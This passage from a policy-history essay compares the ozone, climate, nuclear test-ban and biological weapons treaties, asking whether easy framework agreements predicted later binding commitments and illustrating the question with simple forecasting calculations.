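The talks around the convention helped. Following the Vienna resolution, UNEP held workshops in 1986 where officials, scientists and companies compared estimates of future CFC use and the cost of cutting it. The discussion shifted from spray cans to total production, which let each country decide which uses to give up first and removed the cause of the earlier deadlock. But governments could have held the same workshops without a convention, because UNEP had been coordinating work on ozone since 1977. At most, the convention kept the negotiators together and gave them a date.

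**The ozone hole.** On 16 May 1985, eight weeks after the Vienna conference, three British scientists reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted a loss on that scale. The discovery alarmed the public and came before every important change of position, but its influence on the Montreal talks is hard to establish. When the agreement was signed in September 1987, scientists still disagreed about the cause of the hole. Aircraft measurements tying it to chlorine from CFCs became public two weeks later. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, denied that the hole had driven the agreement.

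The effect of science on the later phase-out is easier to trace. In early March 1988 the chairman of DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the populated northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the likely cause. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

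The usual account is that DuPont supported the treaty because it had substitutes to sell. Downs writes that the main American producers had responded quickly to the evidence by developing acceptable substitutes, which gave them a reason to lobby for controls. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* instead says that some of the companies that had lobbied against the protocol developed profitable substitutes after governments had adopted it, and that by the early 1990s they were pressing for stricter limits to enlarge their market.

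The dates favour the second account, although the companies knew before Montreal that they could probably replace CFCs. DuPont had identified candidate compounds in the 1970s and largely stopped work on them around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market justified the investment. That September, DuPont and the main American industry association came out in favour of an international limit. When the protocol was agreed, the companies still had no replacements to sell in quantity, and it created the market that justified developing them.

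American companies had another reason to support a treaty in 1986. The Clean Air Act required the US government to regulate CFCs if it judged them a danger to the ozone layer, and an environmental group had sued to force a decision. If the United States acted alone, American producers would bear costs that their European rivals escaped, whereas a treaty would bind both. The US government then changed its position, and in November 1986 it proposed a freeze followed by a near-total phase-out. The European Community had resisted anything beyond a freeze, but it accepted a 50 percent cut the following year.

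**Trade restrictions.** The protocol banned imports of the controlled substances from countries that had not joined, starting in 1990, and provided for later limits on products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Benedick said the restrictions were meant to deny outsiders a competitive advantage and discourage producers from moving their factories abroad. Suppose staying out saves a country $10 million a year in conversion costs. Without the restrictions, it would do better outside, because it benefits from other countries' cuts either way. If the restrictions cost its exporters $15 million a year, it does better by joining. The cost of staying out also rises with each new member, because fewer markets remain open to outsiders.

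These rules cannot explain why governments changed their positions before 1987, because they were part of what those governments then agreed to. They may help explain why other countries joined later, but the evidence is divided. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* cites research that found the rules persuaded several countries dependent on CFCs to join, and a 2003 study by Beron and colleagues that disputes this finding.

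In London in June 1990, richer countries agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs that poorer countries would face in giving up CFCs. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had demanded such help, so the fund was probably decisive, although the import ban, which also began in 1990, probably added to the pressure. The fund still pays for the treaty's expansion. In November 2026 the parties approved another $695 million for it, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

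### How deep was the protocol?

Some economists doubt that Montreal was a hard agreement. Downs and colleagues cite two analyses from 1994. Scott Barrett argued that the protocol may have achieved little more than the world would have gained if each country had followed its own interests. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler concluded that it "codified reductions in CFC emissions that polluters were voluntarily prepared to accomplish". Downs and colleagues add that most of the cuts came before ratification.

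The American case supports this view. US government analysts estimated that avoiding the harm, mainly skin cancer, was worth far more to the United States than controls would cost, even if no other country acted. A country in that position gains by making cuts regardless of what others do, so it is not in a prisoners' dilemma, and a treaty that requires those cuts has little depth for it.

The point about timing is weaker. A company that expects a signed treaty to become law will start changing its products before ratification, so the protocol may have caused some of the early cuts.

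Defenders of the protocol can also point out that the parties went from a 50 percent cut to a full phase-out within three years, and then moved the phase-out date forward by four years. A treaty that only recorded existing plans in 1987 would not explain this. But the London amendment, which set the full phase-out, also partly recorded existing plans. In March 1989, fifteen months before the London meeting, the European Community and the United States had both declared support for a phase-out by 2000, though each may have found that decision easier because the other was bound by the protocol.

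The protocol was deepest for countries that had hardly begun to use CFCs. China and India were planning to put refrigerators into hundreds of millions of homes, and CFCs were the cheap and familiar way to do it. Without the fund and the trade rules, they had good reason to use them. The trade rules also complicate Barrett's argument. If a treaty punishes states that stay out, few will have much to gain by doing so, and their weak incentive to defect may be a result of the treaty's own enforcement.

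The 1987 targets were probably shallow for the United States and deeper for the European Community, and the system as a whole probably became deep when it took in the developing world. This is a problem for the view that progress on easy agreements predicts progress on hard ones. If Montreal was shallow, then Vienna was an easy agreement followed by another fairly easy one. If the system became deep later, that was mostly because of the protocol's voting rule, its trade restrictions, the fund and the new substitutes, none of which came from Vienna. Montreal did a great deal to bring about London and Copenhagen, but it already had binding targets and penalties for outsiders, which a declaration of principles lacks.

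### What a forecaster could have known in mid-1985

The Vienna Convention was very weak evidence of governments' willingness to cut CFCs, because they would have signed it whether or not a deep cut was achievable. The European Community supported it while refusing to cut CFCs, and the United States supported it while asking for a rule that it already followed.

The same conference also provided better evidence, because negotiators there tried and failed to reach the hard agreement, on CFC limits. Suppose that before Vienna the forecaster from the earlier example sees a 10 percent chance of a deal by 1987 on a 50 percent cut. The convention has a likelihood ratio of 95/90, as before, which alone would raise her estimate slightly. She thinks the talks on CFC limits had a 70 percent chance of failing in March 1985 if a deal by 1987 was within reach, and a 95 percent chance if it was not. If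 she treats the convention and the failed talks as separate pieces of evidence, the conference as a whole should lower her estimate to about 8 percent.

Some facts available in mid-1985 supported a higher estimate. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter, so a deal needed the consent of only a few producers. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue. The American lawsuit was under way, the negotiators had a date for resuming talks, and *Nature* had reported the ozone hole in May. A forecaster who weighed these facts might reasonably have gone well above 8 percent, but she would have been relying on the structure of the industry and American law, and hardly at all on the convention.

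She should have raised her estimate much more after the events of 1986. American producers had opposed controls for a decade, so their support for an international limit that September was far more likely if a deal was coming than if it was not. If she put the chance of that support at 60 percent with a deal coming and 15 percent without one, the news would have raised her estimate from 8 to about 26 percent. The American proposal in November should have raised it again.

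## Climate change: the same design without the same result

When governments turned to climate change at the end of the 1980s, they copied the ozone treaties. Greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas, warm the planet by trapping heat in the atmosphere. In 1992 governments adopted a framework convention with no binding limits on these gases, and nearly every country joined. World emissions are now more than 50% higher than in 1990.

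### Borrowing the ozone design

Leaders at the time openly treated the ozone treaties as a precedent for climate. In November 1989 Margaret Thatcher, then the British prime minister, told the UN General Assembly that the world needed a framework convention on climate and already had "a model" in the ozone treaties. She wanted the convention ready by 1992, with binding protocols to follow. A month later the General Assembly called for a framework convention and protocols containing concrete commitments. The diplomat who had chaired the Vienna and Montreal conferences thought the ozone treaties might serve as a model, but warned that the science of warming was uncertain.

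The expectation lasted until at least 2019, when the *New York Times* ran an editorial headlined "The World Solved the Ozone Problem. It Can Solve Climate Change." Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019) replied that the editorial was mostly correct but missed the key differences between the two problems.

Canada had promoted an alternative, a "law of the atmosphere" that would cover every kind of air pollution in one treaty, much as the law of the sea covers the oceans. But the United States had rejected the law of the sea after years of talks, while the ozone talks had gone from a framework treaty to binding cuts in thirty months.

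Another precedent, a 1979 convention on air pollution that crosses borders in Europe and North America, had the same structure as the ozone agreements. Governments added protocols on sulphur to it in 1985 and 1994, but Battaglini and Harstad cite studies that found these two protocols had not cut emissions below the level they would have reached anyway. Nobody had that evidence in 1992, but it suggests that the negotiators took their lesson from the more successful of two cases.

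The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. *The International Climate Change Regime* (Bodansky 2005) describes it as the "constitution" of the international effort. It required its members to count and report their emissions, and it set richer countries the aim of returning to their 1990 level by 2000. *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum* (Crossen 2003) notes that it merely encouraged members to stabilise emissions. As at Vienna, governments could agree because the negotiators had removed the hard part, in this case a binding target, which the United States would not accept. The US Senate approved the convention in October 1992.

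By 2000, American emissions were about 14 percent above their 1990 level. Richer countries as a group met the aim, but mainly because industry in the former Soviet bloc collapsed.

### Kyoto's targets and the Senate's vote

At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the climate convention's members agreed that its aim was too weak and opened talks on binding targets for richer countries. The Berlin terms set no new targets for developing countries, whereas the ozone treaties had given them ten extra years to make each cut.

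In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol five months later anyway. Ratification required 67 votes, so even if all five senators who had not voted on the resolution supported Kyoto, 62 others would have had to change their minds. President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

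The Senate had approved the convention less than five years before the 95 to 0 vote, so its approval of the easy agreement did not predict approval of the hard one, even though the same institution decided on both. Senators had given up almost nothing by approving the convention. The later vote was much better evidence about Kyoto because it concerned the terms that the hard agreement would contain.

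Kyoto required richer countries to bring their emissions of six gases to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. It could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including richer countries responsible for 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. By June 2003, Crossen reports, 110 parties had ratified, but they accounted for only 43.9 percent of those emissions. Without the United States, the protocol needed Russia, whose ratification in 2004 brought it into force. Russia did not have to cut its emissions, because its target allowed it to emit as much as in 1990 and its emissions had fallen by about a third since then.

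Kyoto's members wanted enforcement this time, so they set up a compliance committee with an enforcement branch. A country that missed its target would lose 1.3 times the shortfall from its allowance in the next period, but it could escape the penalty by leaving. Canada withdrew in 2012, when its emissions were nearly a fifth above their 1990 level and its target was 6 percent below that level. American emissions that year were only a few percent above their 1990 level, partly because cheap natural gas had replaced coal. The countries that stayed in Kyoto met their targets, some by buying credits from others, but world emissions kept rising.

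### From Copenhagen to Antalya

Governments had set December 2009 as the deadline for a broader agreement that would include the United States and China. At the conference in Copenhagen, a small group of leaders drafted a short accord in the final hours, and several countries objected to it. Nearly every decision under the convention needs consensus because its members have never agreed on voting rules, so the conference could only "take note" of the accord. Under the ozone treaties, by contrast, a two-thirds majority can tighten an existing limit for everyone.

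The Copenhagen accord invited each country to list a target of its own choosing. The 2015 Paris Agreement made this the general method. Its members aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to pursue 1.5°C. Each must submit a pledge every five years and report its progress, but is not legally required to meet the pledge. Dawn (2025) reports that 195 parties adopted the agreement.

UNEP compares these pledges with the agreement's goals every year. Its October 2026 report found that full delivery of current pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The lowest path that returns warming to 1.5°C by 2100, after decades above it, needs a 45 percent cut. Staying below 2°C would take a 24 percent cut, according to UNEP's summary, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously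 short' on climate action* (2026) reports that warming would reach 2.6°C this century if countries kept their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies.

Emissions came to 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. They grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year after that. Over the past decade, 63 countries lowered their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, and 124 countries raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

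Countries on course to keep their pledges may not be doing much. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) points out that they have typically chosen targets that they would far exceed on current trends. This is the selection effect that Downs and colleagues described, here in an agreement that lets each member choose how demanding its target is.

The latest annual conference, in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November 2026, two days late. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that countries settled 36 agenda items but adopted no overall political deal. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a proposed pact that contained no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*,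 and write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weak terms on finance. Countries also failed to agree on how to reform their decision-making. Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed up to a target for electricity to supply 35 percent of the energy consumers use by 2035.

The United States was officially absent from COP31 in Antalya. It had accepted the Paris Agreement in September 2016, without a Senate vote, and gave notice of withdrawal in November 2019 (United Nations, 2019). It left a year later, rejoined under President Biden in 2021, and left again in January 2026. The next month it gave notice that it would also leave the 1992 convention, effective 27 February 2027. E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) describes that exit as unprecedented. Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is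 all in' at COP31* (2026) reports that Democratic politicians in Antalya, who had just won congressional elections, promised that the country would rejoin the Paris Agreement. A future president could do so quickly if the country were still in the convention, but lawyers disagree about whether rejoining the convention would take a new Senate vote.

### Why ozone was the easier problem

With both ozone depletion and climate change, each country pays for its own emissions cuts, while the benefits go to everyone. But almost all the conditions that made ozone depletion manageable were missing for climate change.

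| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the gases | A few families of chemicals, from a handful of producers | Fossil fuels, which supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and also farming and forest clearance |
| Estimated cost and benefit to the United States | Montreal: $21 billion against about $3.6 trillion | Kyoto: $325 billion against $12 billion |
| Substitutes when binding targets came | Companies expected to have them within about five years | Solar power and batteries cost far too much for wide use |
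| Concentrated losers | Chemical companies that could sell the replacements | Coal companies, and oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia, where oil brings in more than half of government revenue |
| Penalty for staying out | Bans on trade in the controlled gases | None |

The cost figures for Montreal come from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and those for Kyoto come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. They are rough, and Kyoto's benefits look small partly because it left out developing countries and required only modest cuts. Still, the gap is too large for better estimates to close. The agency calculated that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion from the Montreal cuts even if it made them alone.

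*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) compares the two protocols to explain why the United States joined the first and rejected the second. Sunstein concluded that the perceived costs and benefits of climate action would have to improve greatly before the United States accepted a climate treaty. He also wrote that even ending all American and Chinese emissions "would not make a major dent in the problem", because the gases build up over time. That is too strong, since the two countries now produce more than a third of the world's emissions, but neither could protect itself by acting alone.

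Environmental goodwill explains less of the difference between the ozone and climate agreements. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, recount Sunstein's observation that the United States supported ozone controls early and opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases, while Britain did roughly the reverse. If success on ozone had revealed a general willingness to cooperate on the environment, the same governments should have led both times. Ranking countries by their enthusiasm in 1987 would have put the United States and Britain, two of the most important, in the wrong order for 1997.

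The lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) objected to Sunstein's reliance on cost-benefit analysis and put more weight on the much broader range of activities that cause climate change and the larger range of measures needed to deal with it. Opponents of climate policy noticed this difference too. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigned against Kyoto, Lieberman contrasted a specific class of chemicals with "the ubiquitous by-product of all fossil fuel use" and doubted that Kyoto could work as intended. The paper wrongly called the threat to the ozone layer greatly exaggerated, but it was largely right that the ozone precedent would transfer poorly to climate change.

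Trade sanctions like those in the Montreal Protocol would also be harder to apply. Making almost any product releases carbon dioxide, so similar sanctions would cover most of world trade. The EU has begun to charge importers for the emissions from making steel, cement and a few other goods, but under its own law, and in Antalya many developing countries complained about the charge.

HFCs, the refrigerant gases that replaced CFCs, allow a nearly controlled comparison of the climate and ozone treaties. Kyoto covered HFCs but did little to limit them worldwide. *Building an Effective Climate Regime* describes how American negotiators struggled to decide whether to seek cuts in a "super-greenhouse gas" through the climate treaties or the ozone treaties. In 2016, governments agreed to limit HFCs by amending the Montreal Protocol, and the US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to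 27. Nearly the same countries belong to both sets of treaties, so a difference in general willingness to act can't explain why one worked and the other did not. HFCs had few producers, substitutes were available, and the ozone treaties already had a fund and trade rules. This comparison can't separate the effect of an easier problem from that of a better institution, but carbon dioxide had neither advantage.

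### What lowered the projections of warming

Projected warming has fallen since Paris, and defenders of the convention give it some of the credit. Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable* reports that projections based on current policies had dropped by about 1°C since 2015, and that promises to reach net zero covered about 70 percent of world emissions. UNEP believes Paris played a key role in this progress and in the growth of renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025).

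The convention plausibly helped in several ways. Its reporting rules gave governments a common method for counting emissions, which they needed to compare pledges and measure the gap. Its annual conferences set deadlines, and a ministry that has to submit a pledge must first work out what the country could do. These benefits depend on members continuing to take part. According to Dawn, the United States has typically paid 22 percent of the convention secretariat's budget. Its departure therefore weakens the institution as well as reducing the membership.

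Small changes in the projections are poor evidence of diplomatic success, though. UNEP's estimate of warming with all pledges met was 2.6 to 2.8°C in 2024, 2.3 to 2.5°C in 2025, and 2.6°C in 2026. PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) attributes 0.1°C of the fall in 2025 to changes in method.

Cheaper technology is the main rival explanation. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that electricity from new large solar plants cost about 90 percent less in 2024 than in 2010. The price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by a similar proportion. Manufacturers learn as they produce, and each doubling of total solar panel production has historically cut the price by about a fifth. At that rate, ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. The few countries that subsidised early solar panels therefore made them cheaper for every other country, whether or not it had signed a climate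 agreement.

Low prices also change what an agreement has to do. In Battaglini and Harstad's model, green technology can replace sanctions because it lowers the cost of compliance. If a treaty costs a government 6 to keep and the sanction for breaking it is 5, the government will break it. If cheaper technology lowers the cost to 4, the government will comply. If solar power becomes cheaper than coal, it will build solar plants without any treaty. In 2025 solar plants and batteries made up most of the generating capacity that American companies added, while their government was leaving the Paris Agreement.

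The treaties may have contributed to the low prices. Germany, which had a Kyoto target to meet, created much of the early market for solar panels through its subsidies after 2000, and Chinese factories then expanded to supply that market. But the United States and Japan had paid for solar research since the oil crises of the 1970s to reduce their dependence on imported fuel, and China supported the industry in large part because it hoped to export. Kyoto probably made prices fall sooner, but it is harder to argue that they would have stayed high without it.

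Neither explanation fits recent years well. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment, puts warming under current policies at 2.7°C, above its estimate of 2.6°C for 2021 to 2024, and finds that progress has essentially stalled for five years. Governments met every year in that period and submitted a new round of pledges, and clean energy kept getting cheaper. Cheap solar power adds to a country's energy supply, but a coal plant closes only if demand grows slowly enough or the government forces the owner to shut it. Forcing a closure imposes costs on particular companies and workers, and the Paris Agreement leaves that decision to each country.

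## Nuclear tests and biological weapons: settling the easy half first

The ozone and climate negotiators began with general aims and left most binding duties for later. Negotiators on nuclear tests and biological weapons accepted binding duties at once, but only for the part that was easiest to settle, and promised to keep talking about the rest. Countries eventually signed treaties on the rest, banning all nuclear tests 33 years after the partial ban and chemical weapons nearly 21 years after the ban on biological ones. Nuclear treaties have become a common model for proposed AI treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI.

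### Three inspections or seven

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of about 15 million tons of TNT, nearly twice what its designers expected, and radioactive fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm grew as scientists found fallout in every region of the world. In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on ending all tests, and within days all three had stopped testing.

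Underground tests were the main difficulty. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and scientists monitoring from another country could not always tell the two apart. To confirm a test, someone had to visit the site and look for radioactive debris. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists agreed on the design of a worldwide network of more than 160 staffed stations, backed by inspections. They thought it could identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons. A kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

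New American research soon cast doubt on this. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, a history from the main US scientific advisory body, describes the most troubling finding. A bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity shakes the rock far less, by a factor of 100 or more according to the calculations of the time. A 50-kiloton test could therefore look like a half-kiloton one. Soviet negotiators dismissed the research as an excuse to avoid an agreement, while American opponents of a ban treated it as proof that nobody could verify one.

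By early 1963 President Kennedy was willing to accept seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither leader felt politically secure enough to propose it. A full ban was also much further away than the difference in inspection numbers made it seem, because the two governments had not agreed on how large an area the inspectors could search or who would be on the teams. The Soviet Union offered to host three automatic seismic stations, and the United States wanted eight to ten.

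### The partial ban and the tests that followed

In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties, one banning all tests and requiring inspections, and the other banning all but underground tests without inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both, the second because it would let testing continue. Two months later the Cuban missile crisis brought the two sides close to nuclear war, and pressure for an agreement increased. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, which he said the West would use for spying, and accepted the idea of a partial ban. Negotiators finished the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days.

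The treaty needed no inspectors because the tests it banned are hard to hide. Wind carries radioactive debris from an atmospheric explosion across borders, where aircraft can collect it on filters. The sound of an underwater explosion travels thousands of kilometres through the ocean. Satellites can detect radiation from a test in space, and the United States launched its first two such satellites a week after the treaty took effect. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* records that both sides considered their existing systems good enough for all three environments.

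The treaty was also easy to accept because both countries could go on developing weapons through underground tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only after Kennedy promised four safeguards, including a continuing programme of underground tests and strong weapons laboratories. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

The number of tests did not fall for long after the treaty. Testing peaked in 1962, with 178 tests, according to *Frequently asked questions* from the CTBTO, which monitors nuclear testing. From 1965 to 1974 the five nuclear powers carried out 620 tests, or 62 a year, compared with about 50 a year in the ten years to 1962, which included a pause of nearly three years. Countries set off a little under 600 nuclear explosions before the treaty and have set off nearly 1,500 since.

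The treaty was therefore a shallow limit on weapons development, but it did more to reduce fallout. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union moved all their tests underground, which they might not have done without the treaty, and gave up testing their largest bombs and studying explosions at high altitude. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

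### Did the partial ban make a full one less likely?

Kennedy presented the treaty to Americans as a first step, and in its preamble the parties declared that they sought to end all tests "for all time" and were determined to continue negotiating. But for the next 14 years they made little serious effort to negotiate a full ban. The National Academies blame the treaty itself, because ending American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere reduced public and diplomatic pressure for one.

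American polls fit this explanation. The historian Paul Boyer found that 64 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 percent did in 1964. Fallout had given people a personal reason to oppose testing, and underground tests produced very little of it. Events in Soviet Kazakhstan suggest that opposition can also grow when an underground test leaks. Radioactive gas escaped from a test there in February 1989, and a mass protest movement formed within weeks. The Soviet government cancelled many planned tests, and the test site closed in 1991.

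Still, other events in the 1960s may also have weakened public pressure for a full ban. Fear of war eased once the Cuban crisis had passed, and the Vietnam War soon took up much of the peace movement's attention. Continued pressure probably would not have been enough anyway, since no full ban was reached between 1958 and 1963, when public alarm was at its height. The disagreement over inspections and the opposition of the armed forces and weapons laboratories would have remained even if atmospheric tests had continued.

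The safeguards may have done more lasting harm than the public's loss of interest. To win military support for the partial ban, Kennedy had committed the United States to testing underground and to maintaining the laboratories that did it. A forecaster could have learned more from these promises than from the signatures on the treaty. Suppose that in August 1963 she gave a full ban within ten years a 20 percent chance, and thought the Joint Chiefs were 90 percent likely to get such promises if no full ban was coming and 45 percent likely if one was. Learning of the promises would have halved the odds and lowered her estimate to about 11 percent.

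The next agreement on testing was easier still. In 1974 the American and Soviet governments wanted a treaty ready for a summit between President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalls that the delegations had to draft a limit on the size of underground tests with the number left blank. Agreeing to a limit before choosing the number revealed very little about whether the two governments would accept a low one. They settled on 150 kilotons, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb and high enough to avoid most problems of verification. Supporters hoped that later governments would reduce the limit to zero, while some advocates of a full ban feared that a formal threshold would delay it. Nobody ever lowered the limit, and the treaty did not take effect until 1990.

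President Carter reopened talks on a full ban in 1977, and this time the negotiators nearly settled the dispute over inspections. The United States stopped demanding a fixed quota of compulsory visits because it had concluded that a country that had cheated would never let inspectors in, and that a refusal would itself be informative. Instead, either side could ask for a visit, and the other would have to agree or explain why none was necessary. The Soviet Union also accepted ten automatic stations on its territory. But the American weapons laboratories still opposed a ban, and military leaders worried that they could not rely on ageing weapons without testing them. Carter needed those leaders' support for the second SALT treaty, so he put off the difficult decisions. The talks lost their remaining chance when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Inspections had dominated the argument for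 twenty years, but settling most of that dispute did not produce a ban, because powerful people also wanted to keep testing.

In 1988 six other governments proposed amending the 1963 treaty to make it a full ban, and by 1989 enough members had joined them to force a conference. But an amendment needed the consent of all three original parties, and at the conference in January 1991 the United States made clear it would block one. The partial ban lacked the majority voting that made the ozone limits easier to tighten.

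### How the full ban came about

Five years after that conference, the United States signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests. In the meantime the Cold War had ended, and most of the demand for new weapons had ended with it. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990. In 1992 Congress imposed a pause on American testing, which President Clinton extended. The laboratories received billions of dollars for computer simulations and for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so they could maintain existing weapons without nuclear tests.

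Countries without nuclear weapons also had unusual bargaining power. In 1995 they had to decide whether to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which they had promised not to acquire such weapons. They agreed to make it permanent, and as part of the settlement the nuclear powers promised to complete a full test ban by 1996.

The partial ban did help the push for a full one. The preamble of the NPT, which countries signed in 1968, repeats the partial ban's pledge to seek an end to all tests. At the NPT's review conferences in 1975 and 1980, countries without nuclear weapons criticised the United States and the Soviet Union for the lack of progress. By 1995 the pledge was more than thirty years old, and these countries could now withhold their support for extending the NPT if the nuclear powers ignored the pledge.

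The negotiators in Geneva needed consensus, as do those in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and India refused to agree. *30 years later* (2026), published by IPPNW, an international movement of doctors against nuclear weapons, recounts that the talks ended that August without consensus. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September by 158 votes to 3. By then all five established nuclear powers had stopped testing, although France and China had each carried out a final test earlier that year. Under the treaty they would give up the option of resuming tests, which mattered to their armed forces, but much of the change in their behaviour came before the treaty was adopted.

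The treaty is still not in force, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of September 2026. It requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list of states that had nuclear reactors when governments negotiated it, so each of them has a veto, which no single government had over the Montreal Protocol. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Russia remains a signatory but revoked its ratification in 2023.

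Even so, few countries have tested nuclear weapons since the treaty was signed. India and Pakistan did in 1998, and North Korea is the only country known to have tested one this century, most recently in 2017. It's hard to say how much of this restraint comes from the treaty, since the established powers had stopped testing before they signed it.

### Testing policy in 2026

In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the testing of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary quickly denied any plans for nuclear explosions, and according to the Council on Foreign Relations none had taken place by September 2026.

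The United States accuses China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and Russia of several, which both countries deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) puts the alleged Chinese explosion at ten tons, less than a thousandth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Tests that small raise the same verification problem as in 1959. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives in a tunnel, meant to help the United States detect muffled tests of the kind it suspects China of conducting.

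Inspectors might be able to settle the accusation against China, but they have no right to go there until the treaty takes effect. Existing monitoring data on the 2020 event are inconclusive, according to Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). In October the US mission to the United Nations dismissed the norm against testing as "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", although the United States is one of the nine countries that must still ratify the treaty before inspections can start.

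Governments have made some progress towards a smaller step. In May, France, Britain and the United States proposed talks among the five established nuclear powers on better ways to detect tests of any size. CNN reported in October that Washington and Beijing had discussed visits to test sites, and that China had proposed visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had made no such proposal.

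### Why biological weapons came first

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but governments could still make and store them. By the late 1960s negotiators were working to ban possession of both kinds. In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first. Armies had large stocks of chemical weapons, some had used them in war, and many governments thought they needed their own to deter an attack.

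Commanders had much less confidence in germs, which act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies, and it had no interest in encouraging poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon that could kill as many people. After that decision, a treaty would require the United States to give up almost nothing more, so its depth for the American government was close to zero.

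The Soviet Union, its allies and many non-aligned countries objected to a separate treaty on biological weapons. They feared that it would delay a chemical ban indefinitely. They also thought it might weaken the 1925 protocol by implying that gas was more acceptable than germs, at a time when American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. In March 1971 the Soviet Union changed its position, and by August it had agreed on a text with the United States. To reassure the other objectors, the text committed members to continue negotiating in good faith towards an early agreement on chemical weapons.

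Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It bans the development, production and storage of biological weapons, but it created no inspectors or organisation to check compliance. It let a member that suspected another of cheating complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member, including the United States and the Soviet Union, could veto an investigation. An earlier British draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the American and Soviet text left this out.

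Western officials accepted these terms partly because they thought verification was impossible. A factory can use the same tanks to grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. The officials also reasoned that if biological weapons had little military value, other governments would gain little by cheating.

### A secret programme and a failed protocol

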